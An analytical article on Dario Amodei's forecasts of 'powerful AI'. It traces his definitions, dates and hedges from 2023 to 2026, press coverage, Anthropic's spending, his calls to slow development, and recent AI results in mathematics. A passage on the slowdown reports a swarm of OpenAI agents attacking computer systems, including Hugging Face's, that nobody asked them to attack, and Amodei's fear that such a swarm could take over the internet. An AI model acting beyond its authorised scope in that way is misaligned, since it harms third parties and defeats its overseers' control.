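# Dario Amodei's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in "The Adolescence of Technology"

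## What the essay predicts, and how firmly

A "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is Dario Amodei's name for a kind of AI that he expects within a few years. It would be more able than a Nobel laureate in most fields and run as millions of copies at once, each many times faster than a person. Amodei is a co-founder and the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. His plainer term for this kind of AI is "powerful AI", which he prefers to the more common "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). In *The Adolescence of Technology* (26 January 2026), he wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away".

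Amodei's earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), described what powerful AI might do for medicine, poverty and peace if everything went well. The new essay, 38 pages long according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic CEO warns humanity may not be ready for advanced AI* (2026), deals with what might go wrong. Amodei thought that public debate had been full of worry about AI in 2023 and 2024 but had then turned to its commercial promise, just as the real danger drew closer. He wrote the new essay to "jolt people awake", American policymakers above all. He also has a business interest in the subject. Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, did not doubt Amodei's sincerity, but in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity* (2026) he described the essay as partly a marketing message, because its remedies match what Anthropic already advertises as its difference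 from competitors.

The forecast is the essay's premise, and Amodei argues for it in only a few paragraphs, writing that the question of when powerful AI will arrive "deserves an essay of its own". He then asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a new country appears around 2027. Its 50 million inhabitants are all much more capable than any Nobel laureate, statesman or technologist, and they think faster than anyone else. The adviser would want to know whether the country is hostile, whether terrorists could hire its people, and whether a dictator or a company that controlled it could dominate everyone else. Even a peaceful country might put masses of people out of work, or disrupt the world by inventing so much so quickly. The rest of the essay discusses these worries in turn.

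Most of what Amodei says about danger is therefore conditional on the country's arrival, so a reader can accept it while doubting his date. A later date would remove the urgency, but some of his advice would still apply. In a footnote, he says he would oppose selling advanced chips to China even if powerful AI were substantially further off.

### The six properties

Amodei defines powerful AI using terms from present-day systems. A large language model is a program that reads text and computes what is likely to come next. It handles text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. To train a model, developers start with random numbers and adjust them until the model predicts well across trillions of tokens. They then have it practise tasks such as mathematics and programming, and reinforce whatever succeeds. Running the finished model to do work is called inference. Each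 running session is an instance, or copy, and a company can run many instances of one model at once, each on its own task. Training and inference can use the same chips, so a company that has just trained a large model already has the chips to run many copies of it.

The definition has six parts, which Amodei repeats almost word for word from the 2024 essay:

1. The model is "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields", including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
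2. It has every interface open to a person who works remotely: text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it can order materials, direct experiments, and give or take instructions, with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
3. It works alone. Someone can hand it a task that takes hours, days or weeks, and it does the task as a smart employee would, coming back with questions where necessary.
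4. It has no body, but it can operate existing tools, robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. In theory it could design robots for its own use.
5. The computers that trained it can run millions of instances of it, and each instance takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Slow software or the pace of the physical world may hold it back.
6. The copies can work on unrelated tasks, or together as human colleagues do, perhaps with some groups fine-tuned (trained a little further) for particular jobs.

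Amodei thinks powerful AI will probably resemble today's language models in design, but says it might have a different architecture or consist of several interacting models.

A system must have all six properties at once, and some are more demanding than others. The first requires a model to outdo Nobel laureates across "most" fields, from biology to writing, while the second covers everything a person can do at a computer and sets the standard at the best humans alive. Amodei's wording treats these as one standard, but a model could meet the first and still fail the second because it mishandled an online order form. The difference matters because current models are far above people at some tasks and below them at others. Amodei concedes in a footnote that the strengths of models differ from those of humans, but he answers that models are improving "fairly uniformly along every dimension",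 so the unevenness may not matter in the end. If he is wrong about that, the system he forecasts will arrive only when the slowest of the six properties does, and impressive results on the others will be little help in predicting when.

The definition also contains no economic test. Amodei writes in another footnote that powerful AI could exist "in a technical sense" some years before society feels most of its effects. He uses this gap to reconcile his prediction that AI will disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years with his prediction that AI "more capable than everyone" may exist in one or two years. Stable employment figures in 2027 would therefore not by themselves refute the forecast.

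### The claims about time

Amodei attaches dates to three different events, with a different degree of confidence almost every time.

| Event | Time from January 2026 | Amodei's hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI exists | 1–2 years | It "could be" this close, and "could also be considerably further out" |
| Powerful AI exists | 1–2 years | "a decent chance" |
| Powerful AI exists | the next few years | "a very strong chance" |
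| Powerful AI exists | "much less than 5 years" | "I suspect" |
| AI is better than humans "at essentially everything" | a few years at most | It "cannot possibly" take longer, if "the exponential continues" |
| AI autonomously builds the next generation of AI | 1–2 years | It "may be only" this far off |

One to two years from publication means January 2027 to January 2028. Amodei presents this timeline as a repetition of his 2024 essay, but that essay said "as early as 2026". The date has moved later and is still about as far from publication as it was in the earlier essay.

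Amodei's most considered statement gives powerful AI a "decent chance" of arriving in one to two years and a "very strong chance" of arriving in the next few. He introduces even this as an intuition that the essay will assume and that he thinks is "at least somewhat correct", and he denies saying that powerful AI is "definitely" coming in one to two years. He gives no percentages, and a "decent chance" could mean 25% or 60%, so if 2028 begins without powerful AI, nobody will be able to say that this part of the forecast was false. The longer-range claim is easier to test. A later passage on jobs uses the phrase "much less than 5 years", which sets something like an outer limit, so if powerful AI has not arrived by January 2031, his suspicion was wrong.

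Amodei's firmest-sounding claim is conditional. He writes that if "the exponential" continues, AI will surpass people at essentially everything within a few years, and that it "cannot possibly" take longer. By "the exponential" he means the steady rise in what models can do as developers train them with more computing power. He says it is "not certain" that this rise will continue, although he thinks a ten-year record supports it. Someone who expects the rise to slow can therefore accept the conditional claim and still reject the date. The claim also sets a higher threshold than his definition does, where AI has to outdo a Nobel laureate in most fields.

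AI that builds its own successor is a separate milestone from powerful AI in the full sense and might come first, because a system could do the research and engineering needed to train the next model and still write mediocre novels. Amodei cites this milestone as a reason to think the trend alone "probably underestimates" the speed of progress, since AI already writes much of the code at Anthropic.

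Early in the essay, Amodei warns that AI may not advance "anywhere near as fast as I imagine". In a footnote to that warning, he says he has grown more confident over time that AI will surpass human ability across the board, "but some uncertainty still remains". He also writes in the same passage that "Nothing here is intended to communicate certainty or even likelihood", which is hard to square with the "very strong chance" he gives about a page later. The most charitable reading is that the sentence applies to the dangers and not to the date. In the passage on jobs, he writes without a hedge or a date that "In the end AI will be able to do everything". Taken together, these statements show that Amodei is nearly sure AI will surpass human ability, confident that it will do so within several years, and tentative about the one-to-two-year forecast that made the headlines.

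### Figures that do not agree

Amodei gives different numbers of AIs in different parts of the essay. His definition has "millions" of instances, which its last item calls "these million copies", while his thought experiment imagines a country of 50 million people. Near the end, he describes a world with "billions of intelligences" much smarter than humans, though by then he may mean more than one datacenter.

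The essay also gives different figures for speed. Its definition has each instance working at 10 to 100 times human speed. Its thought experiment says AI systems "can operate hundreds of times faster than humans", but the same sentence gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. Ten is the bottom of the definition's range, and "hundreds" is above the top. The two figures could both be right if a copy thinks hundreds of times faster but loses most of that advantage waiting for slower people and machines, though Amodei does not say this. The amount of thinking the country could do varies greatly depending on the number of copies and their speed. Two million copies at ten times human speed would do the thinking of 20 million people, while 50 million copies at two hundred times would do that of ten billion.

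The thought experiment also describes more capable AIs than the definition does. They are "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", while the definition only requires them to be smarter than a Nobel laureate across most fields.

The year 2027 is the most confusing date because it appears twice with different meanings. In the definition, "~2027" is when clusters, the sets of linked chips that train and run models, are projected to be large enough to run millions of instances. Amodei first made this claim about hardware in 2024. In the thought experiment, "~2027" is when the country itself comes into existence. The chips are necessary for that but far from sufficient, since someone must also train a model capable enough to fit the description. The second use is also only a supposition, in a sentence that begins with "suppose", but it falls within the window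 of one to two years, so a reader could easily take it for the predicted date.

Amodei probably caused these mismatches by reusing an old definition alongside a new scenario. They barely weaken the essay's argument about risk, because 5 million such minds would alarm a security adviser about as much as 50 million, but they make the forecast harder to check. The six-part definition is the better standard for checking it, because Amodei offers it to be "precise about what level of AI we are talking about", while the country of 50 million is an analogy he calls imperfect.

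### How the press reported it

Several news outlets made the forecast sound firmer than it was. Axios, which had an advance copy, traced Amodei's concerns in *Behind the Curtain* to a "strong belief that within a year or two, we will face" the country of geniuses. The essay is strongly worded about the next few years, but it gives arrival within a year or two only a "decent chance". The article later quoted the full sentence about the exponential, including the admission that its continuation is "not certain", so an attentive reader could have seen part of the hedge.

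Fortune published two articles on 27 January. Kahn reported Amodei as writing that AI as capable as all humans "will arrive within the next two years", and thought this perhaps his most explicit prediction yet, but Amodei wrote "may" in the footnote. The other article, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’*, had a headline claiming that every AI cluster "will have the brainpower of 50 million Nobel Prize winners". This applied the essay's thought experiment about an imaginary country to all large AI clusters. The article's text was much more careful. It said that powerful AI "may materialize" in one to two years, and it gave 2027 as the date for cluster sizes, as the essay's definition does.

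Semafor kept the "could" for the date but dropped the condition that the trend continue, reporting that "judging by current improvements" AI would soon be better than humans at essentially everything. The Irish Times' *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026) was vaguer but distorted the forecast less, placing the risks from powerful AI "in the years to come". The worst distortion concerned the danger rather than the date. The headline of Panda (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns AI could ‘inevitably destroy humanity’*, turned a phrase Amodei had used to describe a view he rejects into his own warning.

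Amodei is partly responsible if people remember the year 2027 and forget his qualifications, because he sets his scenario in that year and writes that he can feel "the clock ticking down". In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the essay uses "could" where a bolder forecaster would have written "probably will be". Mowshowitz himself gave powerful AI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. He also worried that Amodei had been less careful in other settings, some of them within the previous two weeks, and that people would hold him to the bolder version. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would arrive in one to two years, or perhaps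 one to three.

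## Amodei's definitions and dates, from 2023 to late 2026

The 50/50 hunch of February 2026 is one of about a dozen estimates that Amodei or his company has made public since 2023. They differ in what he expects to arrive, when he expects it and how firmly he said so. Comparing two of them without accounting for all three differences can make him look consistent or unreliable, depending on which two are chosen.

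### The statements in order

In August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei on the Dwarkesh Podcast when AI would reach something like human level. Amodei replied that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed like a "generally well educated human" over an hour of conversation could arrive in two or three years. He thought the main thing that could stop it was a decision by companies or governments to slow down for safety. He said such a model might still be unable to take over AI research, change how the economy works or threaten humanity's existence, though he suspected that AI would reach all these thresholds within a few years.

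Fourteen months later, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could come "as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He then set the question of timing aside to focus on the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives.

Amodei explained his reasoning more clearly in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, from November 2024. He said models had progressed from the level of a high-school student to that of an undergraduate, and were starting to reach the level of a PhD. He extended that trend by eye to predict powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, but said it could still take a century.

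At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Amodei gave the Wall Street Journal a different threshold, AI that is better than almost all humans at almost everything. He did not know whether it would come by 2027, but he doubted it would take much longer. In a statement after the Paris AI summit that February, he compared future AI to a new state populated by highly intelligent people. He said it would appear possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030".

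Anthropic (2025) made the firmest statement on 6 March, when it sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy its recommendations for a national AI plan. It wrote in the announcement that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027", and cited *Machines of Loving Grace* as the source. But Amodei did not forecast that date in the essay; he named 2026 only as the earliest plausible year.

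At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the week before he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei said his 2026–27 forecast of a model at Nobel level across many fields would not turn out to be far off. He also said AI might be six to twelve months away from doing most or all of a software engineer's work from start to finish. In February, his estimate to Patel for the same kind of work was one to two years.

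The February interview is also the only place where he breaks his uncertainty into parts. He attributed about half of the 10% chance that the country of geniuses takes longer than ten years to upheavals such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the world's chip factories. He attributed the other half to tasks whose results are hard to check quickly, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental scientific discovery or writing a novel. Developers train models partly by rewarding results they can check, such as whether code works, so Amodei was less sure that progress would carry over fully to these tasks, although he said it was already carrying over substantially.

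In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that governments were falling behind. He wrote that powerful AI is "likely" if the scaling laws (the regular patterns by which models improve as developers add computing power) continue for "only a year or two longer". On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave no arrival date and asked the industry to slow down.

| Date | Occasion | Threshold | Implied window | Strength of claim |
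|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dwarkesh Podcast | Seems like a generally well-educated human for an hour | August 2025 to August 2026 | "could happen" |
| October 2024 | *Machines of Loving Grace* | Powerful AI (six properties) | 2026 at the earliest | "could", or much later |
| November 2024 | Lex Fridman Podcast | Powerful AI | 2026 or 2027 | If the curves continue |
| January 2025 | Davos | Better than almost all humans at almost everything | 2027 or somewhat later | Unsure of the year, doubts a long delay |
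| February 2025 | Statement after the Paris summit | Like a new state of highly intelligent people | 2026 or 2027, and by 2030 | "Possibly" for the first, "almost certainly" for the second |
| March 2025 | Anthropic | Matches or exceeds Nobel laureates in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| January 2026 | Davos | Nobel level across many fields | Not far off 2026–27 | Stands by the earlier forecast |
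| 26 January 2026 | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Powerful AI (six properties) | January 2027 to January 2028 | "a decent chance" |
| February 2026 | Interview with Patel | Country of geniuses | February 2027 to February 2028, or to February 2029 | 50/50, and 90% within ten years |
| June 2026 | *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Powerful AI | Mid-2027 to mid-2028 | "likely", if the scaling laws continue |
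| 12 September 2026 | *We Must Pace the Frontier* | "critical levels of capability" | None | Slowing down might add a year or two |

### Whether the definition changed

Amodei's formal definition hardly changed between his 2024 and 2026 essays, so he did not meaningfully lower the standard in writing as the date approached.

Amodei's definitions are looser when he talks. "Better than almost all humans at almost everything" requires less depth than a Nobel laureate has, but more breadth than "most relevant fields". Anthropic's wording for the White House is slightly easier to satisfy than the essay's, because a model only has to match Nobel laureates rather than surpass them. Its list of example disciplines also leaves out writing, one of the skills Amodei finds hardest to predict, so it no longer includes the original's "extremely good novels".

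In 2023, Amodei's threshold was an AI system that was a good conversational partner, and he said explicitly that such a system might not change the economy. People who treat his "two or three years" from 2023 as a failed forecast of powerful AI are therefore criticizing him for a claim he did not make.

Patel's experience shows why the choice of threshold matters. In February 2026 he told Amodei that the 2023 forecast had been right but that he felt unsatisfied, because he had assumed that a machine able to pass for an educated person for an hour would automate large parts of white-collar work, and it had not. His human video editors spend months learning his tastes and his audience's, and he asked when a model would be able to learn the same skill on the job. Amodei said the country of geniuses would be able to do this, and gave his hunch of one to two or one to three years.

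He was less definite about how. Today's models learn a lot in training and can learn more from the text in front of them, but they do not go on learning from experience as an employee does. Amodei thought the first two kinds of learning "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, then said he did not know for sure, and that they would get "a large fraction of it" with possible gaps. He also thought there was a good chance that the third kind, continual learning, would be solved in a year or two. The gaps matter for judging the forecast, because a system that did most of what the geniuses are supposed to do might meet the standard Amodei used in conversation but not his written definition.

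Amodei also doubled the size of the imagined country, from 50 million geniuses in January to 100 million in June, when he divided them among military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other work. Both figures are illustrations and do not change the definition.

By September, Amodei was writing about how dangerous AI systems could be instead of what they could do. *We Must Pace the Frontier* uses "critical levels of capability" to mean those at which a misbehaving system could do catastrophic damage. A model might reach these levels without being able to write a good novel, and Amodei did not say how they relate to the six properties.

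### Whether the date slipped

The date did slip, but how far depends on which statements are compared. In 2024 Amodei gave 2026 as the earliest case, and in February 2026 his central estimate was about 2028, but comparing an earliest case with a central estimate exaggerates the slip. In March 2025 Anthropic expected the technology around the start of 2027, and in January 2026 Amodei's earliest case was January 2027, so a comparison of those two statements shows no slip.

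Amodei's earliest dates are easier to compare. In October 2024, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and the start of that year was 15 months away. In January 2026, he wrote that it could be as little as a year away, which means January 2027. If he originally meant the start of 2026, his earliest date moved 12 months later over those 15 months. The slip is smaller if he meant the end of 2026, which his wording permits.

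The central estimates moved further. Amodei's extrapolation for Fridman and Anthropic's expectation both centre on about the start of 2027. In February 2026, Amodei's hunch was that the country of geniuses had an even chance of arriving within two years, or perhaps three, which puts the central estimate at February 2028 or February 2029. The estimate thus became one to two years later in the 11 months after Anthropic wrote to the White House, so the forecast arrival came no closer. Part of this shift may come from comparing Anthropic's confident written statement with Amodei's spoken guess, but Amodei's own words to Fridman point to the same earlier date.

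Between January and June 2026, by contrast, Amodei's window moved by five months because his wording barely changed while time passed. In January, "one to two years" meant January 2027 to January 2028, and in June, "a year or two" meant mid-2027 to mid-2028. His confidence also rose, from a "decent chance" to "likely", but both changes are compatible with a single unchanged forecast. Someone who gives an event even odds of happening by February 2028 should give it somewhat better than even odds by the middle of that year. The June claim also depends on the scaling laws continuing, so it is not quite as strong as the word "likely" suggests.

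Amodei has been less consistent about the latest date he expects. His "almost certainly no later than 2030", from February 2025, roughly agrees with his "much less than 5 years" from January 2026. The 90% he gave Patel for a ten-year period is much weaker, since it leaves a one-in-ten chance that the country of geniuses will not have arrived by early 2036. Later in the same interview he raised the figure to "99%, 95%" and said he had "very high conviction" that it would come within a few years. The 90% figure accounts for wars and other disasters, which he may have left out when he named 2030, but it still conflicts with being almost certain of the earlier date.

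Amodei remembers his early forecast as bolder than it was. He told Patel that in *Machines of Loving Grace* he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027", and called this a hunch that might be off by a year or two. His recollection is closer to Anthropic's March 2025 version of the forecast than to what he wrote in the essay. Given that margin of error, he would not be surprised if powerful AI arrived in 2029, two years after the later date he remembered.

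### Forecasts that have come due

No deadline for powerful AI has passed. Anthropic's predicted window of late 2026 or early 2027 has begun, and the first essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date. But the dates for several of Amodei's smaller forecasts have passed, and the best known of these concerns computer code.

At a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve months. The first period ended between June and September 2025, and the second date was March 2026.

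Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that the first part had "happened, at least at some places", naming Anthropic and many of the companies that use its models. Axios had likewise reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products. Amodei recalled making the forecast "eight or nine months ago", but he had made it eleven months earlier. This small error would move the deadline from September to about December 2025, and he did not say in which month Anthropic reached 90%.

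Whether he was right depends first on whose code one counts. He had spoken of "the code" without naming a company, and most listeners would have taken him to mean code in general, or at least code across the software industry. Anthropic is an unusually favourable case, since its engineers build the tools, have every reason to use them and know them better than anyone. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was writing "much of the code at Anthropic", and in June that it was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". "Most" is a weaker claim than 90%, and major AI companies employ a small part of the world's programmers. If that was still true nine months after the deadline, the forecast was wrong about code in general. For Anthropic it was probably right, or nearly so, though the figures come from the company itself.

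The second dispute is about the unit. Patel objected that lines of code are a poor measure of how much work a machine has taken over. Compilers, the programs that translate what a programmer writes into instructions a chip can run, already produce all the lines that computers execute, and nobody concludes that compilers have replaced programmers. Amodei agreed, and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". He complained that people had heard him predict the end of 90% of software jobs. He then set out a series of harder tests:

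- AI writes 90% of the lines of code.
- AI writes all of them.
- AI does 90% of a software engineer's tasks from start to finish, including testing, setting up computers and writing memos.
- AI does all the tasks that software engineers do today.
- Demand for software engineers falls by 90%.

Amodei expected AI to pass all five quickly, but passing one is little evidence that it will soon pass the next. An engineer who no longer types code still has to decide what to build, check that it works and fix what goes wrong. In February 2026 Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up work by 15–20%. He put the speedup six months earlier at perhaps 5%, which "doesn't register". That was August 2025, inside the original forecast window. So if AI was writing nine-tenths of Anthropic's code when the forecast fell due, his estimate implies that it was barely speeding up the company's work.

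The forecast that AI would write "essentially all" code by March 2026 did worse. Amodei could point to individuals who had reached that stage, including engineers at Anthropic who write no code themselves. But in June he described AI as writing "most of the code", which is well short of essentially all of it, even at the companies furthest ahead.

The periods covered by Amodei's 2023 forecasts have also ended. Patel credited him with the one about the well-educated human. In the other, he told the Senate in July 2023 that models might be two to three years from enabling large-scale biological attacks. Soon afterwards he told Patel that this was a substantial risk and "could be 50-50". The three years ended in July 2026. In his June essay he treated dangerous hacking ability as a fact, but wrote that biological risks "may soon follow". That wording suggests the biological danger has come more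 slowly than he feared, though this does not count heavily against him because he had put the odds at about even.

Kahn noted in January that Amodei's forecasts of AI's impact had not always been right. The record supports this, although Amodei's narrow predictions of what a model would be able to do have been fairly accurate. He and his listeners have done worse at predicting what would follow from those capabilities. A more serious problem for the one-to-two-year forecast is the margin of error he claims for himself. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected since 2023, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". That margin is small for a ten-year forecast, but it is as long as the whole period the January forecast covers.

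### What Anthropic's spending suggests

Amodei also has to act on his forecast, because Anthropic must order computing power a year or two before it can use it. Patel pressed him on this in February, arguing that a company that expected a country of geniuses by 2028 would want the largest datacenter it could get, since work of that quality would be worth trillions of dollars a year. Yet Amodei had described Anthropic as more responsible about spending than its competitors, and he conceded that it was spending somewhat less than some of them.

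He answered with the example of Anthropic's revenue, which had grown about tenfold a year, from nothing to $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and between $9 billion and $10 billion in 2025. If this continued, it would reach $100 billion a year at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power on that assumption and revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. It would also go bankrupt if growth were fivefold instead of tenfold, or if the tenfold growth came a year late. If he ordered too little, Anthropic would lose some customers and some research but survive.

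Most of this caution concerns customers rather than the technology. Amodei thinks large companies will need time to approve, install and learn to use even a very capable AI, and that a cure for a disease will still have to go through trials and manufacture. Trillions in revenue might therefore come one or two years after the country of geniuses exists, or conceivably five. If that is right, he can be confident about when powerful AI will arrive and still refuse to risk the company on a prediction of when the revenue will follow.

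Patel was not fully convinced. If existing firms were slow to hire the geniuses, he said, the geniuses could start their own companies, or Anthropic could set them to work on AI research. Amodei replied that more computing brings diminishing returns, so $1 trillion a year would not buy much more progress than $300 billion. Patel thought Amodei was acting like someone who expected AI to generate trillions of dollars in about ten years. Amodei disagreed, saying he found it hard to see how the industry could fail to earn trillions before 2030. He described a slow but plausible case in which the country of geniuses arrives in 2028 and the trillions come two years later.

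At one point, though, he gave a reason for holding back that has nothing to do with customers. He said that if the country of geniuses came in mid-2028 instead of mid-2027, a company that had bet on the earlier date would go bankrupt. This is doubt about the technology itself. A person who gives a date even odds, and who would be ruined by a one-year delay, ought to buy less than the date would justify. His spending therefore fits the 50/50 hunch very well and the stronger language of the January essay much less well, so the hunch is probably the better guide to what he believes.

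His caution is also relative, since Anthropic was still buying "a hell of a lot", in his words, and he expected the whole industry to build on the scale his forecast implies. He estimated that the industry would add 10–15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026, and that the amount added would triple each year to about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10–15 billion a year per gigawatt, that would cost $3 trillion or more a year.

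Events since then suggest that he was too cautious, at least about demand. Amodei had explained to Patel that an AI company makes a profit when it has underestimated demand, because computing power meant for research goes to paying users instead. Anthropic had told investors to expect profits from 2028. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), by September 2026 it had already made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had allowed for this possibility in February. The early profits are evidence that customers are adopting AI faster than he was willing to bet, which weakens his main reason for caution, but they don't show how close the models are to the six properties.

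### A date that depends on whether companies slow down

All of Amodei's dates up to June 2026 rest on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI down, which he mentioned in 2023 and then mostly left unstated. One reason was that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023, as he explained in September, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Another was that he thought slowing down was essentially impossible, because authoritarian states would carry on if democracies held back. Puel (2026) recalled in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)* that he still held this view in January 2026.

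Two things changed his mind. The first was that since about the summer, he wrote, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the entire internet. This is the closest the September essay comes to giving a date, and it applies only to that particular disaster.

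The two developments affect his forecast in opposite ways. If progress did speed up in the summer and companies continue as before, powerful AI should arrive sooner than he thought in June, but it will arrive later if they follow his advice. He wrote that slowing down might give researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Adding one to two years to the June window of mid-2027 to mid-2028 gives a rough range of mid-2028 to mid-2030. That whole range falls before January 2031, the limit implied by "much less than 5 years", so the kind of slowdown he wants could make the forecast that made headlines wrong without contradicting the longer one.

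It is uncertain whether anyone will slow down. Amodei's plan has three steps. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees, which is the only step it can take alone. Evaluators could then check whether the company keeps its promises, but this would not itself limit how fast models improve. Second, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, parts of which would be legally difficult without government support. Third, there would be an agreement with authoritarian governments. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that legislation should include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", the process by which AI builds better AI without people. In January he had predicted that AI might be building its next generation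 by itself within one to two years, so he was now asking lawmakers to help prevent a version of what he had forecast. He still rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

His competitors reacted warmly. IT-Online's *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (2026) reported that xAI founder Elon Musk had posted "Dario is right", and that OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had told employees the company was considering slowing down. OpenAI had also delayed a model called Astra the week before to strengthen its safeguards. This is weak evidence of a lasting change, particularly since the companies are competing for customers and investors.

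Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. Karpf has long argued that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable, because regulation shapes what companies find profitable to build. This is an objection to both Amodei's remedy and the way he forecast in January, since extrapolating from past progress assumes that companies will keep spending and governments will stay out of the way.

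The call for a slowdown also makes the January forecast harder to judge. If powerful AI has not arrived by January 2028, Amodei or his defenders could say that companies delayed it by holding back. Testing that claim would require checking whether governments passed binding limits, whether companies kept finished models from the public or stopped using them for research, and whether spending on new datacenters fell. If none of these things happened, a late arrival would count against the forecast.

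## Whether AI is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields

AI systems have already done things no human had managed. Most of these feats bear on the first of Amodei's six properties, being smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields. His three tests for this are proving unsolved theorems, writing extremely good novels, and writing difficult codebases (all the code that makes up a program) from scratch. Three of the five fields he names, mathematics, programming and engineering, have no Nobel Prize, so the comparison there has to be with people of similar standing, such as winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics.

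People who disagree about whether AI has reached this level often have different thresholds in mind. The lowest is beating the best humans on some hard problems. The next is beating them across most fields, as the definition requires. The highest is being better than humans at "essentially everything", which Amodei expects within a few years if the trend continues. A model can pass the lowest threshold and still be far from the highest. Amodei makes a similar point in a footnote about ordinary computers, which greatly exceed people at arithmetic but on their own lack most human cognitive abilities.

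### Mathematics

The best evidence comes from mathematics, and nearly all of it is more recent than the essay. In January, Amodei wrote only that models were "beginning to make progress" on unsolved problems. In April, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) still called no single result a "world-beating breakthrough", though some were comparable to discoveries in professional journals. In May, an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, called this the first time a language model had resolved a somewhat famous problem.

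AI models resolved two more conjectures in July, with very little human help. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, someone told OpenAI's publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to work for at least eight hours on the cycle double cover conjecture, a 50-year-old problem about networks. It returned a proof after one hour. The same newsletter credits Anthropic's Claude Fable, working alone, with refuting the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, which concerns maps that turn one list of complex numbers into another using polynomials. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) explains that if a certain quantity computed from such a map's derivatives is a non-zero constant, the map can be undone near any given point. The conjecture was that another polynomial map could then undo it everywhere, and Fable found a map for which this is false.

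In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize problems that each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and OpenAI's system showed that a solution can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite. Computational Complexity (2026) noted that OpenAI had written the whole result in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, were working on a rival proof with a lot of help from language models. In November they announced a stronger result that needs no outside force acting on the fluid.

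Human mathematicians had done much of the groundwork. In a statement quoted by the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026), Buckmaster credited Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa with the ideas that made his approach possible, and said Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal for them. He described his and Alpöge's part as pushing that work further. theHigherGeometer complained that OpenAI's system had not properly cited the two men. A system can therefore finish a problem of the highest rank without having come up with the idea that made progress possible, although nobody else had been able to finish it.

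Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when *s* is greater than 1 and can be extended to almost all complex numbers. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that, apart from well-understood exceptions, the function equals zero only at points whose real part is 1/2. The locations of these zeros determine how far the number of primes below *x* can differ from a smooth estimate. If the hypothesis is true, the error grows at most slightly faster than the square root of *x*.

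The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a day after the proof was released. Dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same output. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem matched the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already written in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library. Several checking programs, written by different people in different languages, accepted the proof.

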